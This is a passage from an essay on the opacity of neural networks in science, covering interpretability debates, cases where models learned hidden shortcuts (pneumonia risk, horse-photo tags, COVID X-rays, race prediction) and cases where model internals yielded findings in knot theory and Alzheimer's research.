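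Her first example is a simple model of segregation. The economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. The board soon became segregated. Anyone can follow the rule, but at first the model showed only how a city could become segregated. It began to explain why real cities are segregated some twenty years later, when researchers found limited evidence that a preference for similar neighbours affects where people live.

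Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. Deep Patient, developed at Mount Sinai in New York from the records of about 700,000 patients, predicts 78 medical conditions. Doctors do not know why many of these conditions develop. The network did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, and its developers suspected the reason was that doctors test for it at routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little about a patient. This suggests the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, not only the diseases.

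The next network recognises melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs. Dermatologists already have extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer, so they can use the network to help explain why a patient needs a biopsy.

The last network predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five pictures of each person, it could tell a gay man from a straight man 91% of the time, and the figure for women was 83%. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both facial features and orientation. But the network also responded to grooming and to how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with those hormones.

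From these cases Sullivan argues:

1. The three networks are equally opaque.
2. They give people very different amounts of understanding.
3. Something other than opacity must explain the difference, and what varies is the evidence that links each network to the world.

The comparison is good evidence that the link matters. It is weaker evidence that opacity does not, because it holds opacity fixed and so cannot show what would happen if opacity fell. Sullivan also concedes more than her conclusion suggests. She agrees that people would understand very little from a system if they knew only its inputs and outputs. She also relies on a modest form of interpretability, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the result. She uses them to rule out classifiers that tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the background.

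Opacity matters more when the network has learned something new. Dermatologists have general evidence linking the appearance of moles to cancer. If the melanoma network has learned a visual pattern that no dermatologist has noticed, that evidence does not cover it, and researchers have to identify the pattern before they can test it. People therefore usually have to reduce the opacity before they can establish the link for machine-unique knowledge.

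### Patterns that come from the network

Someone who looks inside a network may misread what is there. In his work on representation, Duede argues that people can learn about the world from the parts of a hidden layer only if those parts stand for parts of the world, and that nobody has given a good reason to think they do. He compares neural networks to lattice gas models, in which physicists simulate a flowing liquid on a grid. These models can reproduce the large-scale flow, but that doesn't mean water moves along a grid.

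Duede's main example is a network that predicts the energy released or absorbed when a material forms. The researchers who studied it reported that its first layer grouped chemical elements by their place in the periodic table, and that later layers dealt with interactions between elements. Duede objects that they assumed from the start that the layers held such contents. He adds that retraining a network can change the role of every unit. To those who reply that the contents are there but are too complex for people, he asks what reason anyone could have to believe in contents that nobody could interpret even in principle.

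The philosopher Jacqueline Harding set three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property. The network must use that information, so that removing it worsens the network's performance. And researchers must be able to cause a mistake by inserting the information, so that the network treats an input as having the property when it does not. A pattern that meets all three conditions is more than a coincidence that an observer has read into the numbers. However, researchers have to name the property before they can run the full test, so it is hard to apply to the patterns that most interest people looking for new concepts.

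In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020), Cameron Buckner considers what such unnamed patterns might be. Adversarial examples are inputs, such as slightly altered photographs, that a network gets badly wrong although people see nothing odd about them. Experiments had suggested that some of these errors come from patterns that people cannot see but that help predict the right label.

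One possibility is that these patterns are real and only look strange to people. Boge and de Regt, in *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, explain this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone observes them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would have to define "green" just as awkwardly. W. V. Quine suggested that evolution has made some properties seem natural to people. Buckner remarks that even Quine would probably approve of scientists following "non-natural features" if they made more progress that way.

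Buckner also raises the possibility that some of the patterns are artefacts, which arise from the way an instrument interacts with the world. A lens flare in a photograph is an artefact. Someone who takes it for an object in the sky is mistaken, but someone who knows how lenses produce flares can use it to work out where the sun was. His reasoning can be reconstructed like this:

1. A pattern that helps a network to predict may exist in the world independently of the network, or may arise from the way the network processes its data.
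2. Accurate predictions alone do not show which of these is the case.
3. People should therefore find out where a pattern comes from before they call it a discovery, and they may still be able to use it if it turns out to be an artefact.

Boge and de Regt describe a case from particle physics that shows why the origin matters. Physicists wanted a network that could detect unknown particles without specifying in advance what to look for. They used an autoencoder, which compresses each image through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it. They trained it on images of ordinary jets, the sprays of particles that come out of a collision, and treated any image it rebuilt badly as an anomaly. It picked out jets from top quarks, which stood in for the unknown particles. Another group then swapped the roles, training the autoencoder on top-quark jets and using it to find the ordinary ones. It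 did worse than random guessing. Images of top-quark jets are more complex, so the original network had probably learned only to rebuild simple images. The poor rebuilding was largely an artefact of the narrow layer. Physicists who know this can still use the rebuilding error as a rough measure of complexity, but they would be wrong to treat it as a sign of new physics.

### Many models for the same data

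Cynthia Rudin's case for simple models starts from Breiman's 32 different networks. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she uses the term "Rashomon set" for all the models that fit a dataset about equally well. She argues that a large Rashomon set often contains at least one model that people can understand, so it is worth looking for that model before settling for an opaque one.

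A made-up example shows how such a set arises. A hospital has records of 100 patients, some of whom turned out to have an infection. The records include whether each patient had a fever and whether their blood test was positive.

| Signs | Patients | Infected |
|---|---|---|
| Fever and positive test | 40 | 36 |
| Fever only | 5 | 3 |
| Positive test only | 5 | 3 |
| Neither | 50 | 5 |

The rule "infected if there is a fever or a positive test" gets 13 patients wrong. Using only the fever gets 14 wrong, as does using only the test, and requiring both gets 15 wrong. The other twelve of the sixteen possible rules for two yes-or-no signs each make at least 45 errors. The four good rules disagree only about the ten patients who had one sign without the other, which is far too few to show which rule is best. All four are in the Rashomon set, although one uses only the fever and another uses only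 the test.

Now suppose that two hospitals each train a small neural network on these records. F is 1 for a patient with a fever and 0 otherwise, and T is the same for the test. The networks compute:

network A = ReLU(F + T) − ReLU(F + T − 1)
network B = ReLU(F − T) + ReLU(T)

Suppose two neural networks take two signs of illness as input, a fever and a positive test. Both output 1 if the patient has either sign and 0 if the patient has neither, so they agree on every possible patient. But network A has a neuron that is active only when both signs are present, while network B has one that is active only for a fever with a negative test. A researcher who examined network B might conclude that fever with a negative test is a separate kind of illness, yet network A has no such neuron and predicts equally well. The structure of a single network therefore doesn't prove that any such structure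 exists in the world. Finding the same structure in many separately trained networks would be better evidence, although they might share it because they had a similar design.

Real cases support Rudin's argument too. American courts have used a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Rudin's group found a three-line rule, based only on age, sex and number of previous offences, that was about as accurate. In *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*, Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo (2019) matched the performance of the earthquake study's network, which had 13,451 adjustable numbers, with a logistic regression that had two. This does not weaken Duede's point about justification, but searching the network's hidden layers would probably not have revealed a deep theory of aftershocks.

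Rudin's argument is strongest for data in a table, where each column already means something, such as a person's age. It is weaker for images and language, because a single pixel or letter means almost nothing by itself. A model first has to build useful variables out of thousands of them, and opaque hidden layers do this. Rudin's group has developed image classifiers that compare, for example, part of a bird with similar parts of birds in the training pictures. People can follow the comparison, but a deep network still calculates how similar the parts are. Nobody has found a short list of rules that writes or translates as well as a large language model. A large Rashomon set makes a simple model more likely but does not guarantee one, because the set might contain only complicated models.

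### Whether people could understand every machine concept

If a complicated model has no simple substitute, the question is whether people can learn to understand the model itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the belief that they can "Explanatory Optimism". Using Kim's two circles, they mark off a region inside the machine's circle for "alien concepts", which affect what the model does but which people could never understand, however good the explanation. An unfamiliar concept is not necessarily alien, since a person might learn it with effort.

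The strong version of Explanatory Optimism is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of such a system. In the weak version, they can understand most of it. Both versions allow people plenty of time, good explanations and tools such as external memory, and both apply only to systems within some "explanatory complexity class", a term that Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. The principle belongs to a larger argument:

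1. Mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if people are able to understand most of the concepts that matter to a network's behaviour.
2. People are able to understand them.
3. Mechanistic interpretability can therefore succeed, at least in principle, and people can learn what machines have learned.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability depends on this human ability. They acknowledge that they offer no argument that people have it, but they mention an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, so perhaps any mind above a certain level can understand any other. The analogy is weaker than it seems, because imitating a computation does not require understanding it. Given enough paper and time, a person could work through every multiplication in a neural network and get the right output, but be no closer to knowing what the representations stand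 for.

A single alien concept that was important to a model's behaviour would refute the strong version of Explanatory Optimism. Refuting the weak version would require showing that such concepts account for most of the important behaviour. Either refutation would have to show that no explanation could work, for example by proving that any accurate account of the concept must be longer than a person could ever use. Hendrycks and Hiscott suspect that something like this is true of large models, but they have not proved it. Failed attempts to explain a concept would not refute either version, because a better explanation might exist, but repeated failures by well-equipped researchers would still be a reason to doubt Explanatory Optimism.

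The principle is harder to test because nobody has defined its complexity classes, so a defender can answer any counterexample by saying that the machine belongs to a higher class than people do. It is also unclear how the principle applies to a network that works by a huge number of special cases, since a person might understand each case but never the whole. Duede's question about why anyone should believe in contents that nobody can interpret is easier to answer. If removing a pattern reliably makes a network worse at its task, researchers have evidence that the pattern does something, even if they can't say what it represents.

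### When a result is strongly novel

Even a pattern that people come to understand may add little to science. The philosophers Emanuele Ratti and Florian Boge have set high standards for what should count as a major novelty. Champion, in *Strong Novelty Regained*, reconstructs the reasoning that they share:

1. A result is strongly novel only if it changes the concepts that scientists use to describe a phenomenon.
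2. A model does not bring about such a change if its designers built existing concepts into it, for instance as labels for the training data.
3. Models built in this way therefore do not produce strongly novel results.

Ratti concludes that machine learning in molecular biology only extends existing theories. Boge thinks neural networks could prompt a radical change in concepts, but that where there is little theory to guide scientists, only unusually gifted ones could make sense of what the network had found.

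Champion replies that the labels may have little to do with what scientists want to learn. In the earthquake study, the labels recorded only whether a block of ground had an aftershock. Scientists already knew what an aftershock was but not how its location depended on the main shock, and the labels did not settle that in advance.

She also argues that a result can be strongly novel without introducing a new concept, and describes several ways this can happen. A result can overturn an expectation, as when a search program (not a neural network) designed an optics experiment that produced a ten-dimensional entangled state from two crystals. The physicists had expected at most nine dimensions, three times three. A result can also sharply reduce uncertainty about which ideas are worth pursuing, as the earthquake network did. Or it can be independent of the theory scientists normally use to classify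 the phenomenon, as when astronomers let an algorithm sort galaxies into ten new classes from 49 measurements.

A result may also draw attention to something that nobody had thought of. Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a model on more than 50,000 arrests in North Carolina to predict which defendants a judge would keep in jail before trial. The defendants' photographs mattered a great deal. To find out why, the researchers generated pairs of artificial faces that looked as similar as possible but got very different predictions, and asked people without expert knowledge to describe the difference. These people said that the faces with a higher predicted chance of release were better groomed and heavier. Factors that earlier studies had identified explained only a small part of the model's success.

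By Champion's standards this result was strongly novel, even though "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced" are ordinary descriptions. The model had found an unnoticed pattern that people could name as soon as they saw it. Champion is more cautious about whether the categories a network forms for itself could give science something stronger. They might differ enough from human ones to change how scientists think, but people would still have to interpret them, and she considers the evidence that single neurons stand for concepts rather weak.

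## Cases in which an opaque model hid a fault

In the study of judges' decisions, the model found a pattern that was worth knowing about and that people could name as soon as they saw it. Other models have learned patterns that made them unsafe or useless in practice, sometimes even though they had done very well in testing.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Verma and Gill (2021) report in course slides that the neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

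A third method produced readable rules, and according to one of them, asthma lowered the risk of dying from pneumonia. The records did contain this pattern. Caruana (2017) explained that doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be in great danger, treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. Asthmatics also tended to seek help sooner. They died less often because of this care, and a hospital that sent them home on the model's advice would have deprived them of it.

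The team decided that the network was too risky for real patients and used logistic regression, in which they could easily adjust the weight for asthma. Although this is the best-known example of a fault hidden in a neural network, nobody had found the asthma pattern in the network itself. People saw it in a readable model made of rules, and Caruana inferred that the network had probably learned it too, since it was trained on the same data. He also worried that the network had learned other bad patterns that the rules had missed.

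More testing on the same hospitals' records would not have exposed the fault, because the asthmatics in those records had also received extra care and mostly survived. The network would have scored well by rating them as low-risk. A trial could have exposed the fault only by withholding that care, which would be unethical. A doctor could spot the problem by reading one line, so the case supports Caruana's side of the 2017 debate better than LeCun's.

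Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the pneumonia data with a generalized additive model. Such a model calculates a separate contribution for each variable and adds them up, with some extra terms for pairs of variables:

risk score = f(age) + g(asthma) + h(heart disease) + …

Doctors can plot each contribution and correct it. The model was as accurate as the best of the old networks, and it showed the asthma pattern again. A history of chest pain or heart disease also appeared to lower the risk. Caruana later pointed out that the uncorrected model works well for a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care. The pattern is a fault only when someone uses the model to decide what care patients receive.

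### A tag on horse photographs

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues studied programs that recognise objects in a standard collection of photographs. One program, which used an older technique than deep learning, recognised horses about as well as a deep network did. The researchers traced each of its scores back through the calculation, dividing the score among the parts that had contributed to it until every pixel had a share. On the resulting heat maps, the important pixels were often in a corner of the picture and not on the horse.

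About a fifth of the horse photographs used to train an image classifier had a tag that named their source. When researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it classified the car as a horse. The test photographs came from the same collection and had the same tags, so relying on the tag had raised the classifier's test score.

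Nautilus describes a similar discovery by Dhruv Batra's group at Virginia Tech, which recorded the parts of a picture a network searched while answering questions. To decide whether a window had drapes, the network searched the bottom of the picture and stopped if it found a bed. Both shortcuts relied on features with definite locations and familiar names, so people recognised them once they knew where to look.

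### COVID-19 models at new hospitals

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) found that such networks failed on images from new hospitals. Developers had often taken images of infected patients from one source and images of other patients from another, so a network could get the right answer by recognising the source, for example from the letters technicians place at the edge of an X-ray.

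The researchers discovered the failure through testing and traced its cause by partly interpreting the networks. They used heat maps, and they trained generative networks to turn a negative image into a positive one so that they could see what changed. They warned that testing at new hospitals is not enough, because a shortcut may work there too. For example, if hospitals everywhere used portable machines for their sickest patients, a network that recognised portable machines would pass the test at each hospital without detecting any disease.

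Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each check for one kind of shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness. If one of these networks can tell the COVID-19 images in a dataset from the others, that shortcut is available to any model trained on the dataset. The paper reports differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early open dataset that computer scientists assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

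### A winning strategy against superhuman Go programs

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any person. It learned mainly by playing against itself, as did AlphaZero, whose chess has taught grandmasters new concepts. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although amateurs could beat it.

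The attacking program lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it, and KataGo does not defend it until it is too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games without help from a computer against a program based on KataGo.

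KataGo's millions of training games had not corrected the fault, presumably because neither side played this way. The case partly supports LeCun's argument for testing, since the researchers found the fault by playing rather than by interpreting the network. But they had to search for a weakness deliberately, and ordinary measures of playing strength had not revealed one.

The fault has been hard to repair. KataGo's developers added positions with such rings to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this repair and two others: repeated training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some of the repairs stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring. One conjecture is that the network counts the empty points next to a chain of stones by passing information along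 the chain, and miscounts when the chain closes into a loop. If researchers confirmed this inside the network, developers would know what to repair but would still have to work out how to repair it.

### Predicting a patient's recorded race from an X-ray

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. Radiologists had generally believed that it was almost impossible to tell this from medical images. On chest X-rays from three large collections, the networks had AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99, and they still scored at least 0.91 on collections they had not trained on. Networks could also predict race from chest CT scans and, less accurately, from mammograms.

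The researchers then looked for an explanation. They tested whether simpler models could predict race from facts about the patients that the images might reveal:

| Information given to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 |
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | up to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build together | up to 0.65 |

None of these came close. Bone density differs on average between the groups, but removing the brightest parts of the X-rays, where bone shows, left the scores at 0.94 or above. But when Gichoya and colleagues trained a network on data with the same mix of diseases in each group, it scored only 0.75, so disease may contribute more than the diagnoses alone suggest.

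The researchers also degraded the images. One filter kept only the broad shapes and another only the fine texture, and networks could predict race from either. The networks still did well on some texture images so degraded that the team's radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. Networks usually did almost as well with a ninth of an image as with the whole. Covering the areas that heat maps marked as important lowered the score, but never below 0.67. Heat maps had exposed the horse tag because it was in one place, but they were of little use here because the information was spread over the whole image.

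The finding fits both attitudes to opacity. It counts as machine-unique knowledge because the networks had picked up a signal in medical images that experts did not know about and could not name afterwards. It is also a hidden risk. *Reading Race* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, warned that if a model secretly used race to misclassify all Black patients, radiologists could not tell from the same images.

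The signal may not be biological. Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social category and note that genetic variation is greater within races than between them. Networks could be detecting differences in how patients live, which hospitals they visit or how staff take their X-rays. It is also unclear whether people can see the signal, because radiologists have never trained for the task.

### What the networks detect

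In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) counted how many pixels of each shade of grey an X-ray contained and discarded their positions, which removed every shape. From the counts alone, their best model distinguished Black patients from others with an AUC of 0.77. The counts still carry some information about build, since fat and muscle affect how bright an image is.

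The settings of the X-ray machine could also affect the shades. To test this, Burns and colleagues used images from a single scanner model and held the voltage and exposure fixed. Networks that saw the whole image scored 0.99, the same as without these controls.

However, William Lotter reported in 2024 that technical factors in how staff take the images influence the prediction of race. One of the most important is the view, meaning whether the beam passes through the chest from front to back, as is common for patients in bed, or from back to front. These results are compatible if the images contain the same information in several forms. A network that can use the view, the fat under the skin and the texture will lose little accuracy when researchers remove only one of them.

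In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict race from X-rays, then selected the images of White and Asian patients for which it was more than 95% confident. A second AI system compared the two sets and proposed descriptions of how they differed. Many of the descriptions for White patients concerned medical devices, such as the position of a catheter's tip, while seven of the top ten for Asian patients mentioned normal findings. The researchers concluded that the network relied largely on such clinical circumstances rather than on biology.

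That conclusion is too strong, because the descriptions show how two sets of images differ but not which differences the network used. On a benchmark with known answers, the system's first choice was right only 47% of the time. Like a probe, the system can find only what people can already name. Catheters cannot explain how networks predicted race from images in which no structure was recognisable.

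*An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) reports that networks predicted race very accurately from magnetic resonance images of the heart, but less accurately when researchers cropped the images tightly around it. Removing the heart from the images made little difference. Much of the signal was in the fat under the skin and in image artefacts, which would not be a new insight into the heart.

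### Whether diagnostic models use race

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that diagnostic models wrongly declared some groups, including Black patients, healthy more often than others. This raised the worry that such models use race to diagnose disease. Gichoya and colleagues suggested that models appear to produce these differences by using their ability to recognise race. Their experiments did not test this, and a network that can learn to predict race when researchers train it to do so will not necessarily use race in diagnosis.

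In 2024, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that, among models that analyze medical images, those that best predicted patients' demographic traits also had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups (Trafton, *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*). This is a correlation, and something else about those models might cause both.

Probes provide some evidence against the idea that diagnostic networks learn to rely on race. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, trained a network to diagnose chest diseases and then probed its activations for race. The AUC was only 0.64, far below that of networks trained to predict race. They also cite work by Ben Glocker's group, who found that race was about as easy to read from a diagnostic network as from one trained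 on everyday photographs. If diagnostic training had taught the network to rely on race, one would expect race to be easier to read from the diagnostic network.

Sutariya and Petersen reduced the signal further in two ways, neither of which required knowing what the signal was. Simply cropping each X-ray to a box around the lungs before training lowered the AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.59 on images from another hospital, and hardly changed the AUC for diagnosis. Blacking out everything except the area around the lungs lowered the AUC for race to 0.57, but also lowered the AUC for diagnosis from 0.74 to 0.70.

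The broadest test so far suggests that some of the unequal errors have a simpler cause. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) examined 117 diagnostic models for chest X-rays. Each model gives an image a score and reports a disease if the score is above a threshold. At each of two hospitals, no model was significantly better at ranking sick patients above healthy ones in one racial group than in another. But the rate of false alarms differed significantly between racial groups for 107 of the models at one hospital and 54 at the other. At the first hospital, the typical gap between the groups with the most and the fewest false alarms was 12 per 100 healthy images.

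When one group's scores are higher overall, the same threshold is stricter for another group, which then has fewer false alarms but also fewer real findings detected. Among patients under 40 at the first hospital, the typical model raised a false alarm on 28% of healthy images from White patients and 13% of those from Hispanic patients. It detected 70% of real findings in the White patients and 50% in the Hispanic patients.

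Lotfinia and colleagues repeated the test with a network whose weights were random, training only a simple classifier on its output. The gap in false alarms was about as large as for the trained networks, so a learned representation of race is not needed to produce it. They suggest that hospitals examine the threshold for each group before retraining a model, although they did not test whether changing it would help. Their samples were too small to rule out moderate differences in ranking. At the first hospital, a typical model's AUC would have had to differ by about 0.08 between groups to reach significance, even before correction for the number of models tested.

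### How often models hide faults

The published cases include only faults that someone noticed, and researchers seldom publish a paper about looking for a fault in a model and finding none. Counting the cases therefore gives no estimate of how common hidden faults are. To estimate that, researchers would have to choose a sample of models before knowing anything about their faults and examine all of them in the same way. The survey of 117 X-ray models comes closer to this, but it tested for only one kind of fault, and many of the models shared the same underlying network and test patients.

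The cases also do not show that readable models hide fewer faults. The readable rules contained the asthma pattern too, but people could see it there. *An Investigation into Race Bias in Random Forest Models* (2023) used measurements of breast scans that people had defined in advance, instead of letting a network form its own. The measurements still contained information about race, and models trained on unbalanced data appeared to be biased. It remained an open question whether such measurements reduce the bias.

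A readable vocabulary can make a fault harder to suspect. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) describes a model that labels photographs of skin with terms dermatologists use, such as erythema (redness). The people who labelled the training images had marked erythema much less often on dark skin than on light skin with the same disease (odds ratio 0.17). The model reproduced most of this difference on new images (odds ratio 0.25), although it was not given the patients' skin type. A doctor who read "no erythema" in its output would understand the term but could still miss the inflammation.

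## Cases in which a model's internals led to a scientific finding

Networks can predict race from X-rays at many hospitals, but nobody has identified the signal they use. To turn a reliable signal into a scientific finding, researchers have to extract a pattern from the network, identify it, confirm it on data not used in the search, and show that nobody knew it before. The published cases differ considerably in how many of these steps they complete.

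### A theorem about knots

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians tell knots apart by invariants, quantities that stay the same when the loop is bent without being cut. Some invariants are geometric and describe the space around the knot. Others are algebraic, such as the signature, which is a whole number. The two kinds come from different branches of mathematics, and mathematicians knew of almost no connections between them.

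Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, trained a network to predict a knot's signature from about a dozen geometric invariants. It was right for 78% of knots it had not trained on, against 25% for guessing, so there had to be some relation. To find out which inputs mattered, they used attribution. They calculated how strongly the loss L reacted to a small change in each input x, and averaged the size of the reaction over all knots:

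importance of input x = average of |∂L/∂x|

Three numbers stood out, all describing a tube-like surface around the knot that unrolls into a parallelogram. One side, λ, runs along the knot. The other, μ, runs around it and is a complex number, so it counts as two inputs. A new network given only these three numbers was as accurate as the original.

The mathematicians on the team then combined the three numbers into a quantity of their own, the "natural slope", which measures how far the parallelogram is from having right angles:

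slope = λ × Re(μ) / |μ|²

A knot's slope is generally close to twice its signature. For one knot with twelve crossings, λ is 27.723 and μ is −1.284 + 0.515i, which gives a slope of −18.6. Its signature is −8, so twice the signature is −16. A linear model that used only the slope predicted the signature correctly 78% of the time, so the slope captured everything about the signature that the network had learned from the dozen invariants.

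The mathematicians first conjectured that the gap between the slope and twice the signature is limited by the knot's volume, another geometric invariant. Several large datasets agreed. They then built about 36,000 unusual knots in order to break the conjecture, and some of them did. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, proved a corrected version, in which σ is the signature, c is a constant, and inj measures how tight the space around the knot gets at its narrowest:

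|2σ − slope| ≤ c × volume / inj³

This is the knot result Duede used as an example. It completes all four steps, with a proof as confirmation. The relation was new to experts who had studied knots for decades.

The network's contribution to the finding is less clear. Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, pointed out that the mathematicians learned from the network only that a relation existed and which three inputs it involved. He thought conventional statistics would probably have worked as well, given a dozen inputs, a simple formula and nearly three million examples. He added that everyone involved had an incentive to play up the AI, because it had made the result famous. His account of the division of labour is fair, since the mathematicians invented the new concept, the slope, themselves. Attribution also relates the output directly to the inputs, and nobody worked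 out what any of the network's 900 hidden neurons represented.

The network contributed more to another result in the same paper, about permutations, the ways of reordering a list. Any suitable pair of permutations has a short polynomial and a graph, which can have 362,880 nodes. According to a conjecture that had been open for 40 years, the graph alone determines the polynomial. Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict the polynomial from the graph, then used attribution to find the parts of each graph that mattered most to the prediction. Those parts contained more edges that stand for a swap with the first or last item than expected. The network had never received the labels that distinguish these edges from others, and the mathematicians had not expected them to matter. This observation helped them find a way to split each graph in two and prove that a suitable split determines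 the polynomial. They also conjectured that every split of this kind works, which would prove the older conjecture. They checked this by computer on about three million graphs but did not prove it.

Davis accepted that ordinary statistics could not have replaced the network here, but noted that its designers had built a good deal of mathematical knowledge into it.

### Features in models of proteins and cells

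An experiment in physics shows how researchers can interpret hidden neurons directly. Krenn's *Physics Insights from Neural Networks* describes SciNet, a network that Raban Iten, Tony Metger and colleagues in Zurich trained to predict where Mars and the Sun will appear in the sky. They narrowed its middle layer to two neurons, which forced the network to summarise the problem in two numbers. The team recognised these as angles measured from the Sun, although all the training data gave angles as seen from Earth. Astronomers have placed the Sun at the centre since Copernicus, so the experiment tested the method and could not have produced a discovery.

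Much of the work in biology has also recovered concepts that scientists already knew. Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences as other language models learn from text. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) report in *From Observation to Insight* that sparse autoencoders trained on one such model, ESM-2, recover features that match well-established concepts, including binding sites (where a protein attaches to other molecules) and common structural motifs.

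A feature that matches a known motif can still point to a new fact about a protein. If the feature is active on a protein whose database entry does not list the motif, the entry may be incomplete. The InterPLM project used its features in this way to suggest missing annotations. Someone would have to check each suggestion, and a correct one would describe the protein with a concept biologists already had.

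Models of single cells have been more disappointing. Geneformer and scGPT learn from records of which genes are active in individual cells, and biologists hoped they would learn which genes control which. Posner and colleagues cite a study of the models' attention patterns, which govern how information about one gene affects the processing of another. The patterns reflected which genes tend to be active together, but such genes don't necessarily control each other, since a third gene may control both. Another study found that such models do not yet outperform simpler methods at predicting what happens when researchers disturb a gene. If the models have not learned which genes control which, better tools for interpreting them will not reveal it.

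### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published a case in which a network's features changed what researchers looked for. Another company, Prima Mente, had trained a large network, Pleiades, on DNA sequences and methylation, the chemical marks on DNA that help regulate genes. Dying cells release DNA fragments into the blood, and a classifier that used Pleiades's activations could detect Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample. It was trained on data from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

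Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* examines which signals a classifier used to diagnose the disease. Earlier studies had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, and the researchers expected the classifier to rely mainly on that. Probes could read both methylation and DNA fragment length from the classifier's activations. To find out which it used, the team trained a sparse autoencoder and traced the diagnoses back to the autoencoder's features. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

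The researchers then built a logistic regression without the network, using only fragment lengths. They calculated seven statistics for each of 354 regions of the genome and kept the 11 most consistently useful of these 2,478 measurements. They built similar models from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the fragments came from, and tested all the models on 25 people from a separate study.

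| Measurements used | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

With only 25 people, the intervals are so wide that fragment length may predict little better than chance, and they overlap too much to show that it predicts better than methylation. A classifier built on these measurements scored 0.51 on data about Parkinson's disease. Goodfire took this as a hint that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's, but a classifier can also fail on new data because they were collected differently.

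The pattern was easy to name because cancer researchers already use fragment length for early detection, but its link to Alzheimer's is new. Goodfire warns that the link may reflect the disease or how the data was collected, and calls the work an "early proof-of-concept". In marketing the same result on its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls it the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering such a model, but the evidence better fits the more cautious description.

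### Glyph and the records of 41,628 patients

In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University made the most thorough attempt so far to carry out all four steps. They used data on 41,628 patients who had had an abdominal CT scan. Three existing networks turned each patient's scan, radiology report and laboratory values into lists of activations. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on each kind of data, using 14,652 of the patients, and obtained 4,285 features.

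The researchers then tested every feature against 141 diseases, checking whether patients in whom the feature was stronger were more likely to receive a first diagnosis of the disease one to four years after the scan. This took 604,185 tests. About 30,000 of them would pass the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by chance, so the researchers divided the threshold by the number of tests, which gave 0.00000008. There were still 4,463 associations that passed, involving 397 features, which the paper calls concepts.

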